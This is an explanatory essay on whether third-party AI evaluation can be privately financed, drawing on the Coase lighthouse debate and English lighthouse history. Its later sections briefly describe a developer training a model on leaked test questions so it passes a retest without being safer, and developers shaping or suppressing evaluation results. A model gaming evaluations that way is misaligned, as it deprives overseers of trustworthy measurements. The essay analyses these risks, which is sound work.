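# Can third-party AI evaluation be privately financed, as Coase said lighthouses were?

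## What is the lighthouse argument, and why apply it to AI evaluation?

In third-party evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI), an organisation (the evaluator) assesses an AI system, or the company that builds it (the developer). The evaluator is neither the developer nor the developer's customer. Evaluators try to find out, for instance, whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, or whether a developer keeps its published safety promises. The work requires scarce specialists and a lot of computing power, and most of the people it would make safer will never sign a contract with an evaluator.

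A lighthouse guides every ship in sight of it, including ships whose owners have paid nothing. Many economists concluded that no private business could make a living by running one, so government would have to do it. John Stuart Mill made this argument in 1848, and Paul Samuelson was still teaching it in the 1964 edition of his textbook *Economics*. Ten years later, in *The Lighthouse in Economics*, Ronald Coase examined how Britain had paid for its lighthouses and reached a different conclusion. Whether his conclusion applies to AI evaluation depends on how far evaluation shares the features that make a lighthouse hard to charge for.

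### Rivalry, excludability and free-riding

A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. A lighthouse beam is non-rival, since a second ship can steer by it without dimming it for the first. A good is excludable if the supplier can withhold it from people who do not pay. A beam that sweeps open water is non-excludable. Economists usually reserve the term "public good" for goods that are both non-rival and non-excludable (*Public Goods*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If the lighthouse instead sent a coded radio signal that only a rented receiver could read, one more ship would still leave no less for the others, but the owner could refuse service to non-payers. Economists call a non-rival but excludable good a "club good".

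A good can move from one class to another when technology or law changes. In 1969, Kenneth Arrow imagined a lighthouse keeper who switches off the lamp whenever a non-paying ship comes into range. Exclusion would be perfect if only one ship were nearby. Coase called the picture "surrealist" and remarked that no British keeper had ever turned off a light to bargain over a charge. Some economists reject the textbook classification altogether. *Why consider the lighthouse a public good?*, an article in the *International Review of Law and Economics*, argues that lighthouses were both rivalrous and excludable. However, "public good" is a fair approximation for a single beam over uncrowded water.

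Free-riding means benefiting from a good while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose two shipowners each value a light at £100 a year, and the light costs £150 a year to run. It is worth having, because together they value it at £200, and if they split the bill each ends up £25 better off. But if only one pays, that owner loses £50 and the other gains £100. Each owner therefore does better by refusing to pay, whatever the other does, so both refuse and there is no light.

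Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods* traces the first clear statement of this reasoning in English to a 1939 footnote by the economist Richard Musgrave. It also credits him with being the first, thirty years later, to define public goods by the two tests of rivalry and exclusion. People contribute somewhat more than Musgrave's reasoning predicts. In laboratory games with the same structure, players typically contribute between 40% and 60% of what would be best for the group, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Contributions shrink as the players repeat the game, though never to nothing. A lighthouse that depended on voluntary contributions might therefore raise enough to open but struggle to keep operating.

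One way round the difficulty is tying, which means financing a good that is hard to charge for by joining it to one the supplier can withhold. Ships can use a lighthouse's beam without paying, but a port can more easily charge them for using its harbour. British lighthouses drew their income from light dues, fees that ships paid at port for the lights they had presumably passed. A supplier that ties goods in this way can be undercut. In the encyclopedia's example, a shopping centre offers free parking, and a competitor next door with no car park to maintain can sell the same goods for less. A port that added the cost of a lighthouse to its charges could likewise be undercut by a port down the coast that did not. Tying therefore works best when every port has to add the charge, or when ships have no other port to use.

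### Cannot charge, or should not charge

The lighthouse is the example in two different arguments, and answering one does not answer the other. The older argument is about whether tolls can be collected. Mill thought it impossible to make ships at sea pay for using a light, so that nobody would build a lighthouse out of self-interest unless the state rewarded the builder "from a compulsory levy". Sidgwick was more careful, writing in *The Principles of Political Economy*, first published in 1883, only that the benefits of a well-placed lighthouse may easily go largely to ships "on which no toll could be conveniently imposed". As Coase points out, this implies that charging other ships might be quite convenient. On the British coast, the ships that were hard to charge were mainly foreign vessels that passed the lights without calling at a British port.

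Samuelson agreed that tolls are hard to collect, but he argued that even if operators could use radar to identify and bill every ship, they should not necessarily do so, because serving one more ship costs society nothing. Suppose that a voyage past the light is worth £5 to a shipowner and the toll is £8. The owner stays away and loses £5, and nobody else gains. This loss occurs even if the toll only covers the lighthouse's costs. On Coase's reading, Mill and Sidgwick did not object to tolls themselves. They argued that it is difficult to exclude ships that don't pay, while Samuelson's additional objection rests on the absence of rivalry.

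Television raised the same question for Samuelson. Scrambling equipment let broadcasters shut out viewers who did not pay, but serving an additional viewer still cost nothing. Hammond traces the resulting dispute in *The Economist as Social Physician*. The economist Jora Minasian objected in 1964 that prices also reveal which programmes are worth making. Samuelson replied that he had never taken a side on subscription television. Minasian's point still has some force, because the rule that an extra user should pay nothing applies to sharing a light that already exists and gives little help in deciding where to build the next one. AI evaluation involves the same trade-off. A free report reaches the most readers, but it leaves the evaluator with no payments from which to learn what those readers wanted tested.

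The toll's effect also depends on its size. Coase compared the £8.9 million that light dues brought in during 1971–72 with a rough estimate of £1,400 million for the yearly cost of running the ships that traded with Britain. The dues were well under one per cent of that cost. They also stopped after a ship's sixth or tenth voyage of the year, depending on its trade, so most ships would pay no dues on one further trip. Coase doubted that the dues kept many ships away, if any. His figures suggest that the loss was small in this case, though they do not refute Samuelson's logic, and any other service would need its own calculation.

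Coase's larger challenge was that no economist, to his knowledge, had comprehensively studied how lighthouses were financed and run. In his own sketch of the English record, he found private individuals who had built and owned lighthouses and lived off tolls that agents collected in the ports. He concluded that economists should stop using the lighthouse as an example of a service that only government could provide. Others have since re-examined the same history and disagreed, including Bertrand (2006) in *The Coasean analysis of lighthouse financing*.

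### Who pays, who produces and who compels

Much of that disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: who finances a service, who produces it, and who compels payment. Mill's reason for public lighthouses was about payment, but he concluded that government should "build and maintain" them, which is about production. That conclusion does not follow, because a state can force ships to pay and hand the money to a private owner. Coase thought Mill's phrase about a compulsory levy probably allowed for this arrangement.

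Under the early English arrangements, private individuals built and ran lighthouses with shipowners' money. The Crown granted them the right to collect a toll at a stated rate, and customs officials commonly collected it at the ports. Coase described the government's role as establishing and enforcing a property right, but a parliamentary committee complained in 1834 that private lighthouses had become a means of "heavily taxing the Trade of the country". Whether the charge is called a price or a tax, shipowners had little choice about paying it. Calling these lighthouses "privately provided" correctly describes who built them and who paid, but omits the Crown's role.

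Samuelson distinguished financing public goods from producing them when critics pressed him. Hammond quotes a 1967 reply in which Samuelson denied that his theory required government to produce public goods. He insisted only that an unaided market could not be relied on to reach the best result.

Proposals for AI evaluation that can sound alike may differ on the same three questions. If a government pays a private laboratory out of general taxation, the evaluator is private but the finance is public. If a law requires developers to hire private evaluators, finance and production are both private, but payment is compulsory. The same is true of a levy, a compulsory charge on a group of companies that goes into a common fund, if the fund pays private evaluators. The arrangement is private in all three respects only when a developer, customer or donor pays a private evaluator voluntarily.

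### What an AI evaluation delivers, and to whom

"Evaluation" covers several kinds of work with different products, and an audit is the broadest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of the most advanced developers as a rigorous outside check on whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true and whether its systems and practices meet the relevant standards. The auditor needs access, meaning the developer's permission to test unreleased models or see information that is not public. The product is a report. Under the paper's proposal, the developer's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full text, while everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. Each report would also state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, because a change to the model or the software around it can make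 them misleading within days or weeks.

Red-team testers try, with permission, to make a system fail or cause harm. They produce a set of attacks that worked, which the developer is usually the first to want because it can repair the faults. Publishing the attacks in full may be unwise while they still work. A capability test measures what a system can do, such as whether it can find flaws in software or plan a laboratory procedure. It produces a score or description that is equally useful to a customer, a regulator or a rival developer.

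A certificate is an evaluator's statement that a system or company meets a specified standard. Its holder can show it to customers or insurers, and the evaluator can decline to issue one to a company that has not paid. This makes a certificate excludable, unlike a published test result, even when both come from the same work.

A published finding is the part of AI evaluation that most resembles a lighthouse's light. Suppose an evaluator reports that the safeguards of a widely used model fail when a user phrases a request in a certain way. A hospital can read the report and change its procedures without making the report less useful to a bank. Once the finding is public, the evaluator has no practical way to keep it from organisations that contributed nothing. The audience can be very large, because so many companies build their products on the same few models. Brundage and colleagues even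 argue that an audit of a company building on such a model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model as well. They expect businesses and government agencies to rely on shared assessments so that each need not test the model for itself. Sharing avoids repeated testing, but it also tempts each organisation, like our two shipowners, to let someone else pay for the test.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) describes the same temptation among developers and governments. A company bears the whole cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit, so each has reason to spend too little and rely on the others. The paper adds that knowledge and testing tools can spread without losing value, but the specialists, computing power and research money behind them are rival. An evaluator who spends a month on one model cannot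 spend it on another, just as a lighthouse keeper could tend only one tower, however many ships used its light. Someone therefore has to pay for the labour, even though sharing the result costs almost nothing.

Some beneficiaries also can't be charged in any ordinary way. An evaluator might find a fault in time to prevent a cyberattack on the water supply of a town that has never used the model or heard of the evaluator. That town is like the ship in Sidgwick's example, which passes the lighthouse but never stops at a port where someone could bill it.

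The lighthouse comparison fails in one respect, because the company being evaluated may also be paying for the evaluation. Shipowners who paid for a light wanted a reliable one, but a developer who pays for an evaluation may prefer a favourable one, since a critical report can lose it customers or delay a product. The developer usually controls access too. Brundage and colleagues note that when developers let evaluators see non-public information, they generally do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's scope and timing and whether its results are published. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for urgent work on alternatives to "auditee pays", the arrangement in which the company under evaluation chooses and pays its own evaluator.

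## Were England's lighthouses privately financed?

Private individuals paid for most of the lighthouses built in England and Wales in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and a few owners grew rich on the tolls. Most scholars on both sides of the argument accept this, but they disagree about whether to call a business "private" when the law required its customers to pay, and about whether shipowners got good value from it.

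### From petition to toll

Henry VIII incorporated Trinity House, a seamen's guild, in 1514. It regulated pilots and supported old sailors, widows and orphans. In 1566 it gained the right to set up seamarks, the landmarks and beacons by which ships steered. Trinity House defended this right but was reluctant to spend money on seamarks. In 1614 some three hundred shipmasters, owners and fishermen petitioned it for lights at Winterton in Norfolk, apparently without result. According to the histories that Coase drew on, Trinity House built no lighthouses between 1610 and 1675, while private individuals built at least ten.

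A private builder could bypass Trinity House's rights with a royal patent. He first collected signatures from shipowners and merchants on a petition to the Crown, which stated that the light would benefit them and that they were willing to pay for it. If the Crown agreed, it granted him a patent to build the lighthouse and charge any ship presumed to have benefited. Later builders obtained the same powers from Parliament. The petition gave some evidence of demand, though Coase thought that kings sometimes used patents to reward people who had served them. Shipowners who had not signed, including any who thought the light worthless, owed the same toll as those who had.

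The toll was a fixed sum per ton of the ship's size, commonly a quarter or half of a penny for each voyage past the light. At a halfpenny a ton, a 200-ton ship owed 100 pence, when a pound was 240 pence. An agent met the ship in port, worked out from its origin and destination which lights it must have passed, and asked for the toll on each. Publishers eventually sold books that listed the lights and charges on different routes.

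Agents usually kept between 5 and 20 per cent of the dues they collected, and foreign ships generally paid double, according to *Organizations and efficiency in public services* (Bogart, Dunn and colleagues, 2021). The paper also cites an estimate that light dues made up 4 to 7 per cent of the cost of a voyage in the eighteenth-century coastal coal trade, much more than the fraction of one per cent that Coase calculated for 1971–72. This heavier burden helps to explain why shipowners later campaigned against the dues.

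Trinity House eventually found a way to keep its rights without risking its funds. It obtained patents itself and leased them to private investors, who paid rent and built the lighthouses with their own money. In return, Trinity House cooperated with the investors instead of opposing them.

### The Eddystone lighthouse

The Eddystone Rocks lie about 14 miles offshore from Plymouth, and at high water only a small crest shows above the sea. When petitioners asked for a light there in 1665, Trinity House said it "could hardly be accomplished". One investor made an agreement in 1692 but never began work. Henry Winstanley took over his rights, and a 1696 agreement let him keep all the profits for five years, after which Trinity House would take half for the next fifty. He built one tower, replaced it with another, and finished in 1699. Four years later a great storm swept the lighthouse away and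 killed Winstanley, the keepers and some of his workmen. By then he had spent £8,000 and taken in £4,000. The government gave his widow £200 and a pension of £100 a year.

The next investors, Lovett and Rudyerd, got better terms. Trinity House obtained an Act of Parliament to authorise the toll, gave them a 99-year lease at £100 a year, and let them keep all the profits. Their wooden tower opened in 1709 and burned down in 1755. About fifty years of the lease remained, so the lease's new owners hired the engineer John Smeaton to rebuild in stone. Smeaton's tower entered service in 1759. The lease expired in 1804 and the lighthouse passed to Trinity House, but the tower stayed in service until 1882.

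The law required ships to pay for the Eddystone light, which protected the builders from free-riders but did not guarantee them a return. Winstanley lost his money when the sea destroyed his tower. Coase said the rocks would have stayed dark for a long time if only people "with the public interest at heart" had been allowed to build there. The rebuilding after the fire supports him, since the owners had half a century of tolls ahead of them and so had good reason to replace the tower at their own expense.

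### How many lights were private, and what they were worth

By Coase's count, England and Wales had 46 lighthouses in 1820. Private individuals or organisations ran 22 and Trinity House ran 24. But Trinity House had built only 11 of its 24. It had taken one over from the council at Chester and acquired the other 12 when leases expired. Coase added those 12 to the 22 still in private hands and concluded that private individuals had built 34 of the 46.

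Coase's count needs some care because he assumed that whoever leased a light from Trinity House had also built and paid for it, which he said "appears to have been the case". His private group includes three lights that belonged to Greenwich Hospital, which had inherited them in 1719. He left out floating lights and the lights that harbour authorities ran for their own ports. Bogart and colleagues count 55 harbour lights in 1834, against 14 in private hands.

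Parliament ended private ownership with an 1836 Act that empowered Trinity House to buy the remaining private lights. The purchases took until 1842 and cost just under £1.2 million. Four lighthouses accounted for nearly nine-tenths of this: Skerries (£445,000), Spurn (£330,000), Smalls (£170,000) and Tynemouth (£125,000). The owners of Smalls had 41 years left on their lease, while the owners of the other three held their rights in perpetuity.

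The buildings accounted for little of these prices. The Skerries lighthouse had cost about £3,000 to build in 1717 (Candela and Geloso, 2018, *The lightship in economics*), and an up-to-date lighthouse cost £3,000 to £6,000 around 1830, so almost all of the £445,000 paid for the legal right to keep collecting tolls. Shipowners had hoped that the change would lower their dues, but in effect they paid for the buyout, because Trinity House had borrowed the money for the purchases and pledged the dues as security. Coase reports that the dues did not come down until after 1848, when Trinity House had repaid the loans.

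### Van Zandt's scale

Many readers concluded from Coase that markets can supply lighthouses on their own. *Lighthouses*, a later survey, describes how the lighthouse became a symbol of the private sector's ability to provide public goods. In *The Lessons of the Lighthouse*, the legal scholar David van Zandt (1993) objected that a simple choice between "private" and "government" hides most of what matters, and proposed a scale of five arrangements instead.

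| Who provides the light | What the state does | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Private owner | Nothing | Payments that nobody can enforce |
| Private owner | Enforces ordinary property rights and contracts | Payments that users have agreed to make |
| Private owner | Fixes the toll, grants a monopoly and enforces collection | A compulsory toll on users |
| Government | Runs the light and enforces collection | A compulsory toll on users |
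| Government | Runs the light | General taxation |

He found no lighthouse that had operated without a compulsory toll or tax money. The owners of private English lights kept the profits, while the state set and enforced the tolls. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, notes that the United States chose to fund lighthouses through general taxation in 1789. Trinity House is harder to classify, because it was legally a private guild with public duties. When the government moved in 1853 to stop it spending light dues on charity, Trinity House protested that the dues were its property. The Board of Trade replied that Trinity House held them in trust for public purposes.

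Van Zandt gives two reasons why private owners wanted the state's help. The first is that they needed it to collect payment. He describes a hermit who tried to run a light on charity, found that he needed a more certain income, and got the mayor of Hull to petition the king for a right to collect dues from ships entering the harbour. The second is that captains needed to trust the price. An owner free to set his own toll might promise a low one and demand more after the voyage. Captains who feared this could take a longer route or sail only by day, and the light would lose its income. A published toll that the owner could not raise removed this fear.

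Hansen (2015) defends Coase by arguing that critics have not found him wrong about the facts, since Coase himself described the Crown's part. Klein (2006), in *Was Coase Right About the Lighthouse?*, accepts the same facts but found Coase's argument much weaker on rereading than he had remembered. Klein's objection is that the article shows only that user fees can replace general taxation, and these fees were compulsory.

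Klein has the stronger argument here. Coase called the owners' property rights "unusual only in that they stipulated the price", but they were also closer to a power to tax than to a shopkeeper's rights, because the holder of a lighthouse patent could bill a ship whose owner had never agreed to buy anything. An ordinary owner may refuse to serve people who have not paid, but can't charge people who never agreed to buy.

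### Compulsion, high dues and poor service

In 2001, the historian James Taylor described a campaign in the 1820s and 1830s against private owners who had made fortunes from lights they had inherited or bought. Merchants complained that high dues held back foreign trade. Bertrand also argued that the system was complicated, collection was expensive, tolls varied widely between lights, and many lights worked poorly. She blamed the poor quality partly on the owners' search for profit and a lack of inspection, and cited the repeated rebuilding of the Eddystone lighthouse.

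Block and Barnett (2008), in *Coase and Bertrand on lighthouses*, agree with Bertrand that Coase failed to show a free market at work, but reject most of her reasons. They reply that an owner whose light went out would normally lose income, and that two accidents half a century apart are weak evidence of neglect. They are right about the Eddystone, where Winstanley was attempting something that Trinity House had thought barely possible. Their point about incentives is weaker, because it assumes that ships pay only for lights that work. A compulsory toll weakens the owner's incentive to maintain the light, since a captain who finds it dim cannot refuse to pay or switch to a better one.

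Block and Barnett insist that light dues were a tax. The way the tolls worked supports their view better than the passage they treat as decisive, in which the Board of Trade uses the word "tax". That passage is not decisive because it concerns the surplus that Trinity House collected on its own lights, and in it the Board distinguished Trinity House from private owners.

Some promoters tried to finance lighthouses without compulsory payments. Bertrand found that Sir John Clayton obtained five patents, all relying on voluntary contributions. He built five lighthouses but lit only two, because shipowners did not pay. She takes this as evidence that it was hard to raise money for a light without force. Block and Barnett suggest instead that shipowners paid for the two lights worth having and declined to support three that were not. Both explanations fit the facts, since shipowners will not pay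 for a light they don't value, or for one they value but hope to use for free. Choosing between the explanations would take evidence of how many ships passed Clayton's lights and how many the lights might have saved.

Block and Barnett also believe that a lighthouse could have made a profit from voluntary payments, although their own research found no case of it. They suggest that an owner might have publicly shamed non-payers, or that shipowners might have formed a club, with insurers charging outsiders more. Captains might also have sent in their sailing schedules, so that the keeper could leave the lamp dark when no paying ship was due. This last idea suits the age of sail badly, because a captain who depended on the wind could not say at what hour he would pass a given headland. A keeper who trusted the schedule might have left the lamp dark when a paying ship was near, and the ship might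 have been wrecked.

### The Nore lightship

The lightship at the Nore, which Candela and Geloso present, is the best candidate for a light that covered its costs without forcing anyone to pay. The Nore is a sandbank in the Thames estuary, on the way into London. Ships that reached it at night often anchored until daylight to avoid running aground. Robert Hamblin, a former barber who ran a coal ship, knew the danger from experience. In October 1731, he and David Avery, who had many projects but little money, moored the first modern lightship there, with two lanterns on its mast.

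Unlike the usual lighthouse patent, Avery and Hamblin's gave them no power to levy dues. They had applied for it to protect an invention, vaguely described as a way of telling one light from another. They charged sixpence for a ship of under 100 tons, a shilling for one of 100 to 200 tons, and eighteen pence for anything larger. Candela and Geloso convert this to between 0.045 and 0.12 pence per ton, when lighthouses typically charged between 0.25 and 1 penny. The partners left parchments in London taverns and coffee-houses, where owners and captains could sign their consent to pay. They also collected subscriptions for the upkeep of the light and for others they planned.

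Economists are interested in the subscriptions because of an argument Earl Brubaker made in 1975. A supplier may be unable to exclude anyone from a public good that already exists, but he can refuse to produce it until enough people have paid. In the example of the two shipowners, each values a light at £100, and the light costs £150. If the builder will start only when both have put down £75, an owner who refuses gets no light and gives up a gain of £25. Payment before production removes the temptation to free-ride, provided that each person's share is needed. The effect weakens as the group grows, because one owner among hundreds can expect the light to go ahead without him. It also does little to cover running costs, because the builder can no longer threaten not to build once the lightship is moored.

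Trinity House petitioned the Crown against the lightship within two months. It complained that Avery and Hamblin had no right to collect "any Duties or Contributions" and objected to the public subscriptions. The Crown cancelled the patent in the spring of 1732, but the lightship was still operating that December, when newspapers reported that it had broken from its moorings. Avery bought out Hamblin and agreed in 1733 to pay Trinity House £100 a year for a 61-year lease, which brought the light into the ordinary system.

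Candela and Geloso say the light was profitable in the two years before that, but they rely on a reconstruction, not the partners' accounts. They use wages, oil consumption and the cost of fitting out ships to put running costs at £298 to £345 a year in 1832 money. They use the number of ships entering London to estimate that the partners could have collected £675 a year if every ship had paid. On these figures, the light covered its running costs if the partners collected roughly half of that, but nothing in their evidence establishes how much the partners collected.

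The cost of the vessels weakens the claim of profit. Their figures imply that Avery and Hamblin spent about £2,800 to £3,500 in the same money to fit out two ships, one for a trial and one for regular service. If every ship had paid, the yearly surplus of £330 to £377 would have taken between seven and eleven years to recover that cost. The income estimate is deliberately cautious, since it leaves out the subscriptions and counts one payment per voyage when ships may have owed two. Even so, it is safer to say that the service covered its running costs than that it was profitable.

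Candela and Geloso argue that Avery would not have agreed to pay Trinity House £100 a year unless he was earning more than that. However, the lease also gave him the legal right to collect dues. He may have accepted it because voluntary payments were disappointing, or to end a fight he could not win.

The case shows that a light could operate without compulsory payment. But it was only one light, it lasted about two years, and its position was unusually good. Every ship that passed the Nore on its way to London would soon reach a place where Avery and Hamblin could ask for money, and many shipowners met in the same few coffee-houses, where a reputation for not paying could hurt them. A light on a remote rock had neither advantage. The partners had announced a second lightship for the Isles of Scilly, which would have been a harder test, but opposition from Trinity House ended their plans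 before anyone could see the result.

### Dues and costs in the early 1830s

Nobody had systematically measured whether private owners did worse than Trinity House until 2021, when Bogart and colleagues attempted it using two sources. A parliamentary committee of 1834 had published the ownership, dues and costs of individual lights, and the Admiralty had listed their position, height and range. The researchers matched 90 of the 92 lights on the Admiralty's list to the committee's figures by name and place.

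| Averages, 1831–32 | Trinity House | Private owners | Harbour authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of light locations | 38 | 13 | 38 |
| Year first built | 1774 | 1674 | 1794 |
| Range of visibility (miles) | 14.6 | 17.5 | 10.4 |
| Distance to nearest port (km) | 14.1 | 9.3 | 3.1 |
| Light dues (pence per ton) | 0.392 | 0.672 | Paid from harbour dues |
| Operating margin | 45% | 77% | Not reported |

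The operating margin, the share of income left after the costs of collection and maintenance, was 77 per cent for private owners and 45 per cent for Trinity House. Private lights were on average a century older, and the Crown might have allowed higher dues for early projects because they were riskier. After Bogart and colleagues adjusted for age, position and distance from port, Trinity House's dues were still 33 to 39 per cent lower.

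Excluding lightships, which were expensive and nearly all belonged to Trinity House, private owners spent about as much as Trinity House on maintenance for each mile of visibility, so they were not wasteful. The main difference was in price. A fixed toll per ton brought in modest sums when there was little traffic and far more as trade grew, while the cost of keeping the lamp lit hardly changed. Trinity House also charged more than its lights cost, and it spent the surplus on charity, supporting more than 8,000 people in 1834.

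The margins somewhat overstate the owners' profit because they leave out the cost of building the lighthouse, the rent on a lease and whatever the current owner had paid for it. The comparison also uses Trinity House's dues after a decade of political pressure. Parliament had criticised those dues in 1822, and *Organizations and efficiency in lighthouse provision* (Dunn, Bogart and colleagues, 2021), the draft of the same study, reports that Trinity House's average for twenty lights fell from 0.534 pence per ton around 1820 to 0.372 in 1832. Some private owners also cut their dues in those years. Of nine private lights that Bogart and colleagues followed through the takeover of 1836, only one had lower dues by 1844, so the threat of reform apparently reduced dues more than the takeover did.

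A single large organisation had a clear advantage in collecting payments. Dunn and colleagues explain why with a simple model. Suppose there are *m* lighthouses and *n* ports, and keeping an agent in one port costs *c*, however many lights the agent collects for. If every lighthouse has a separate owner, each owner needs an agent in every port, and the total cost is *m* × *c* × *n*. If one organisation owns all the lights, it needs only one agent per port, and the total cost is *c* × *n*. With ten lighthouses, 68 ports and £5 per agent, separate owners would spend £3,400 and a single owner £340.

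The real figures come close to this pattern. In 1834 ten private owners had 682 accounts with collectors between them, or about 68 each, while Trinity House had 102 for 39 lights. The model assumes a fixed fee, but agents took a percentage, so the saving had to come through lower commissions. Bogart and colleagues found that Trinity House paid commissions about 3 percentage points lower than private owners did within the same port, when the average was 16 per cent. Part of this saving may have come from a hidden state subsidy rather than from scale, because Trinity House's agents were mostly customs officers, while private owners nearly always used other people.

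### Lights that came with a harbour

Harbour authorities were mostly local trusts or commissions that Parliament had set up, and local shipping interests generally ran them. A harbour authority could not send agents around the coast to charge passing ships. Instead, it collected a single duty from ships that entered its own port and spent the money on docks, piers and lights. Harold Demsetz argued in 1970 that this kind of bundling can make a public good pay, and a harbour fits his argument well.

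Candela and Geloso describe the Nore lightship as a bundle of this kind because its owners, Avery and Hamblin, collected money at the port. Collecting at a port saves the trouble of chasing ships, but a true tie lets the supplier withhold what the customer came for. Harbour authorities could do that, but Avery and Hamblin did not control the port, and nothing suggests that anyone turned a ship away for refusing to pay them sixpence.

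Harbour lights also seem to have been cheap to maintain. In their draft, Dunn and colleagues matched harbour lights with similar lights under other owners and found maintenance costs 44 per cent lower. The published version measures cost per mile of visibility, and its main estimates imply that harbour lights cost 64 to 70 per cent less than Trinity House and private lights as a group. The comparison with Trinity House alone covers only 25 lights in 1832 and is too imprecise to rule out no difference, though figures for 1844 show a clear difference. Between those years, the light at Mumbles in Wales passed from a private owner to a harbour authority, and its cost fell from about twice the average to about half the average.

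Bogart and colleagues think bundling explains part of the saving, since the same workers could repair the docks and the light, and the authority could buy fuel in bulk. They did not test this directly. Harbour lights were also smaller, and nearly half operated only part of the time. The local shippers who paid the bills had reasons to keep costs down with or without bundling.

Tying lighthouse duties to harbours had limits. Parliament authorised the duty, so a captain who entered the port had to pay it. But harbours competed for trade, and he could avoid the duty by choosing another port, a choice he lacked when an agent billed him for a lighthouse. The arrangement also favoured lights that guided ships into a particular harbour, so no port had much reason to pay for a tower on the Eddystone, which mostly served ships going elsewhere. A private builder could not easily copy the method, because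 other bodies already controlled the services he would have needed to sell. *Why consider the lighthouse a public good?* argues that the organisations responsible for lighthouses lobbied to monopolise pilotage, docking and ballast supply, which closed off bundles of services that private owners might otherwise have offered.

Private owners financed and managed English lighthouses and bore the risks, but they nearly always depended on a toll that the law required ships to pay. Harbour lights came closest to being paid for voluntarily, since a captain could avoid paying by staying out of the harbour.

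## Which parts of an AI evaluation can be sold?

Harbour authorities could afford to run lights because ships paid them for something else. An evaluator may be able to do the same, since one piece of work gives it several things to sell. Suppose it spends two months testing whether a model would help an attacker break into company networks. It can send the developer a private report on the faults it found, certify that the model meets a standard, or publish its findings for anyone to read. It also keeps the test, which it can run again on the next model.

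### Four products from one piece of work

| Product | Is it rival? | Is it excludable? | Who would pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private report | No, though the developer may want nobody else to read it | Yes, by contract | The developer |
| Certificate | No, any number of customers can rely on it | Yes, the evaluator can refuse to issue it | A developer whose customers ask for one |
| Published finding | No | No | Donors or government, since each reader can wait for someone else to pay |
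| The test itself | Partly, because each use may expose the questions | Yes, while it stays secret | Developers, governments and other evaluators |

Developers buy private reports so that they can fix faults before anyone exploits them. Many technology companies already buy something similar through bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for each valid fault they report. *Both eyes open* (Bova and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that these programmes find faults steadily for about the cost of a few extra software engineers. Companies offer bounties willingly because they run the programmes themselves and are not usually punished for what the researchers find. The paper warns that companies could become less willing if a regulator began to penalise them for the results. Developers pay partly for privacy, so the businesses that use their models learn nothing from the reports.

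A developer buys a certificate to show to other people, but they may learn very little from it. Harbaugh and Rasmusen note in *Coarse Grades* that pass/fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation, typically keep the exact results confidential, so customers learn that a product passed but not by how much.

An evaluator could make its findings excludable by selling them to subscribers instead of publishing them, but part of the information would still escape. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research on how buyers learn about quality, gives the example of restaurant guides. A diner who has not bought the guide can still see the queue outside a well-reviewed restaurant. If a bank that subscribes to an evaluator's reports suddenly stops using a model, its competitors likewise learn much of what the bank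 paid to know.

An evaluator can also earn money by licensing the test itself to others, but someone has to pay to develop it first. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to organise that development. A government can develop the test itself, a government can work with a contractor, an outside organisation can develop the test with a grant, or an AI company can develop its own. The first three rely on money from government or a grant. The fourth needs no outside money, but it lets the company write the test used to evaluate its own AI.

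### How a test wears out

Unlike a lighthouse, an AI test can lose its value through use. Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the internet. If a test's questions and answers get into that text, a later model may recall an answer instead of working it out, a problem AI researchers call contamination.

Smeaton's lighthouse on the Eddystone stayed in service for 123 years, but an AI benchmark can become unreliable in less than two. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-engineering problems, in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of how well models write code. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called it "increasingly contaminated" and recommended a replacement.

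Besides contamination, the test had faulty marking. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent over the previous six months, so OpenAI examined the problems that models often failed, about 27.6 per cent of the set. At least 59.4 per cent of these, or about one problem in six across the whole test, had marking that rejected correct solutions. Such errors matter far more when models solve four-fifths of the problems than when they solve a third.

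Keeping a test's questions secret protects it from contamination, but not from improvement in the models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examines saturation in about sixty benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to rank models. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score too much alike for it to separate them. Age was the strongest predictor of saturation, and benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as those with public ones. A sample of sixty could miss a modest benefit from secrecy, but an evaluator cannot count on secrecy to keep a test useful for long.

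A test's short life raises the price of each evaluation. If an evaluator spends $2 million developing a test and can use it on only four models, it must recover $500,000 per model, plus the cost of running the test.

Selling one product can also reduce the value of another. A developer would like its private report to include the questions its model failed, so that it can find the fault. But once the developer has the questions, it may train the next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and that model may pass a retest without being any safer. If the evaluator holds the questions back, the test stays valid for longer but the report is less useful. Secrecy also makes an evaluator's work harder to check. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to protect audit criteria against gaming and to make their procedures transparent and reproducible wherever feasible. These aims conflict, because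 nobody can reproduce a test without seeing the questions. Evaluators could ease the conflict by publishing each set of questions after replacing it.

### A $2 million test

Suppose a test of an AI model costs $2 million. Ten firms use the model, and each would gain $300,000 from knowing the result. The public would gain another $4 million, perhaps because fewer attacks would succeed. The result is worth $7 million in total, three and a half times the cost of the test.

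No single firm will buy the test, because it would spend $2 million to gain $300,000. If all ten firms split the cost, each would pay $200,000 and come out $100,000 ahead. Seven firms would still gain by splitting it, at about $286,000 each, so up to three can refuse to pay and hope the others buy the test anyway. If four refuse, the other six would each have to pay about $333,000, which is more than they would gain, so nobody buys it.

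That leaves the developer. It thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the model will pass, which would bring in $3 million from extra sales, and a 10 per cent chance that it will fail. A published failure would cost it $10 million. If the evaluator must publish the result either way, the developer expects the test to bring in:

0.9 × $3 million − 0.1 × $10 million = $1.7 million

This is less than the $2 million cost, so the developer declines. If it may suppress a failure, and a hidden failure costs it nothing, it expects:

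0.9 × $3 million − 0.1 × $0 = $2.7 million
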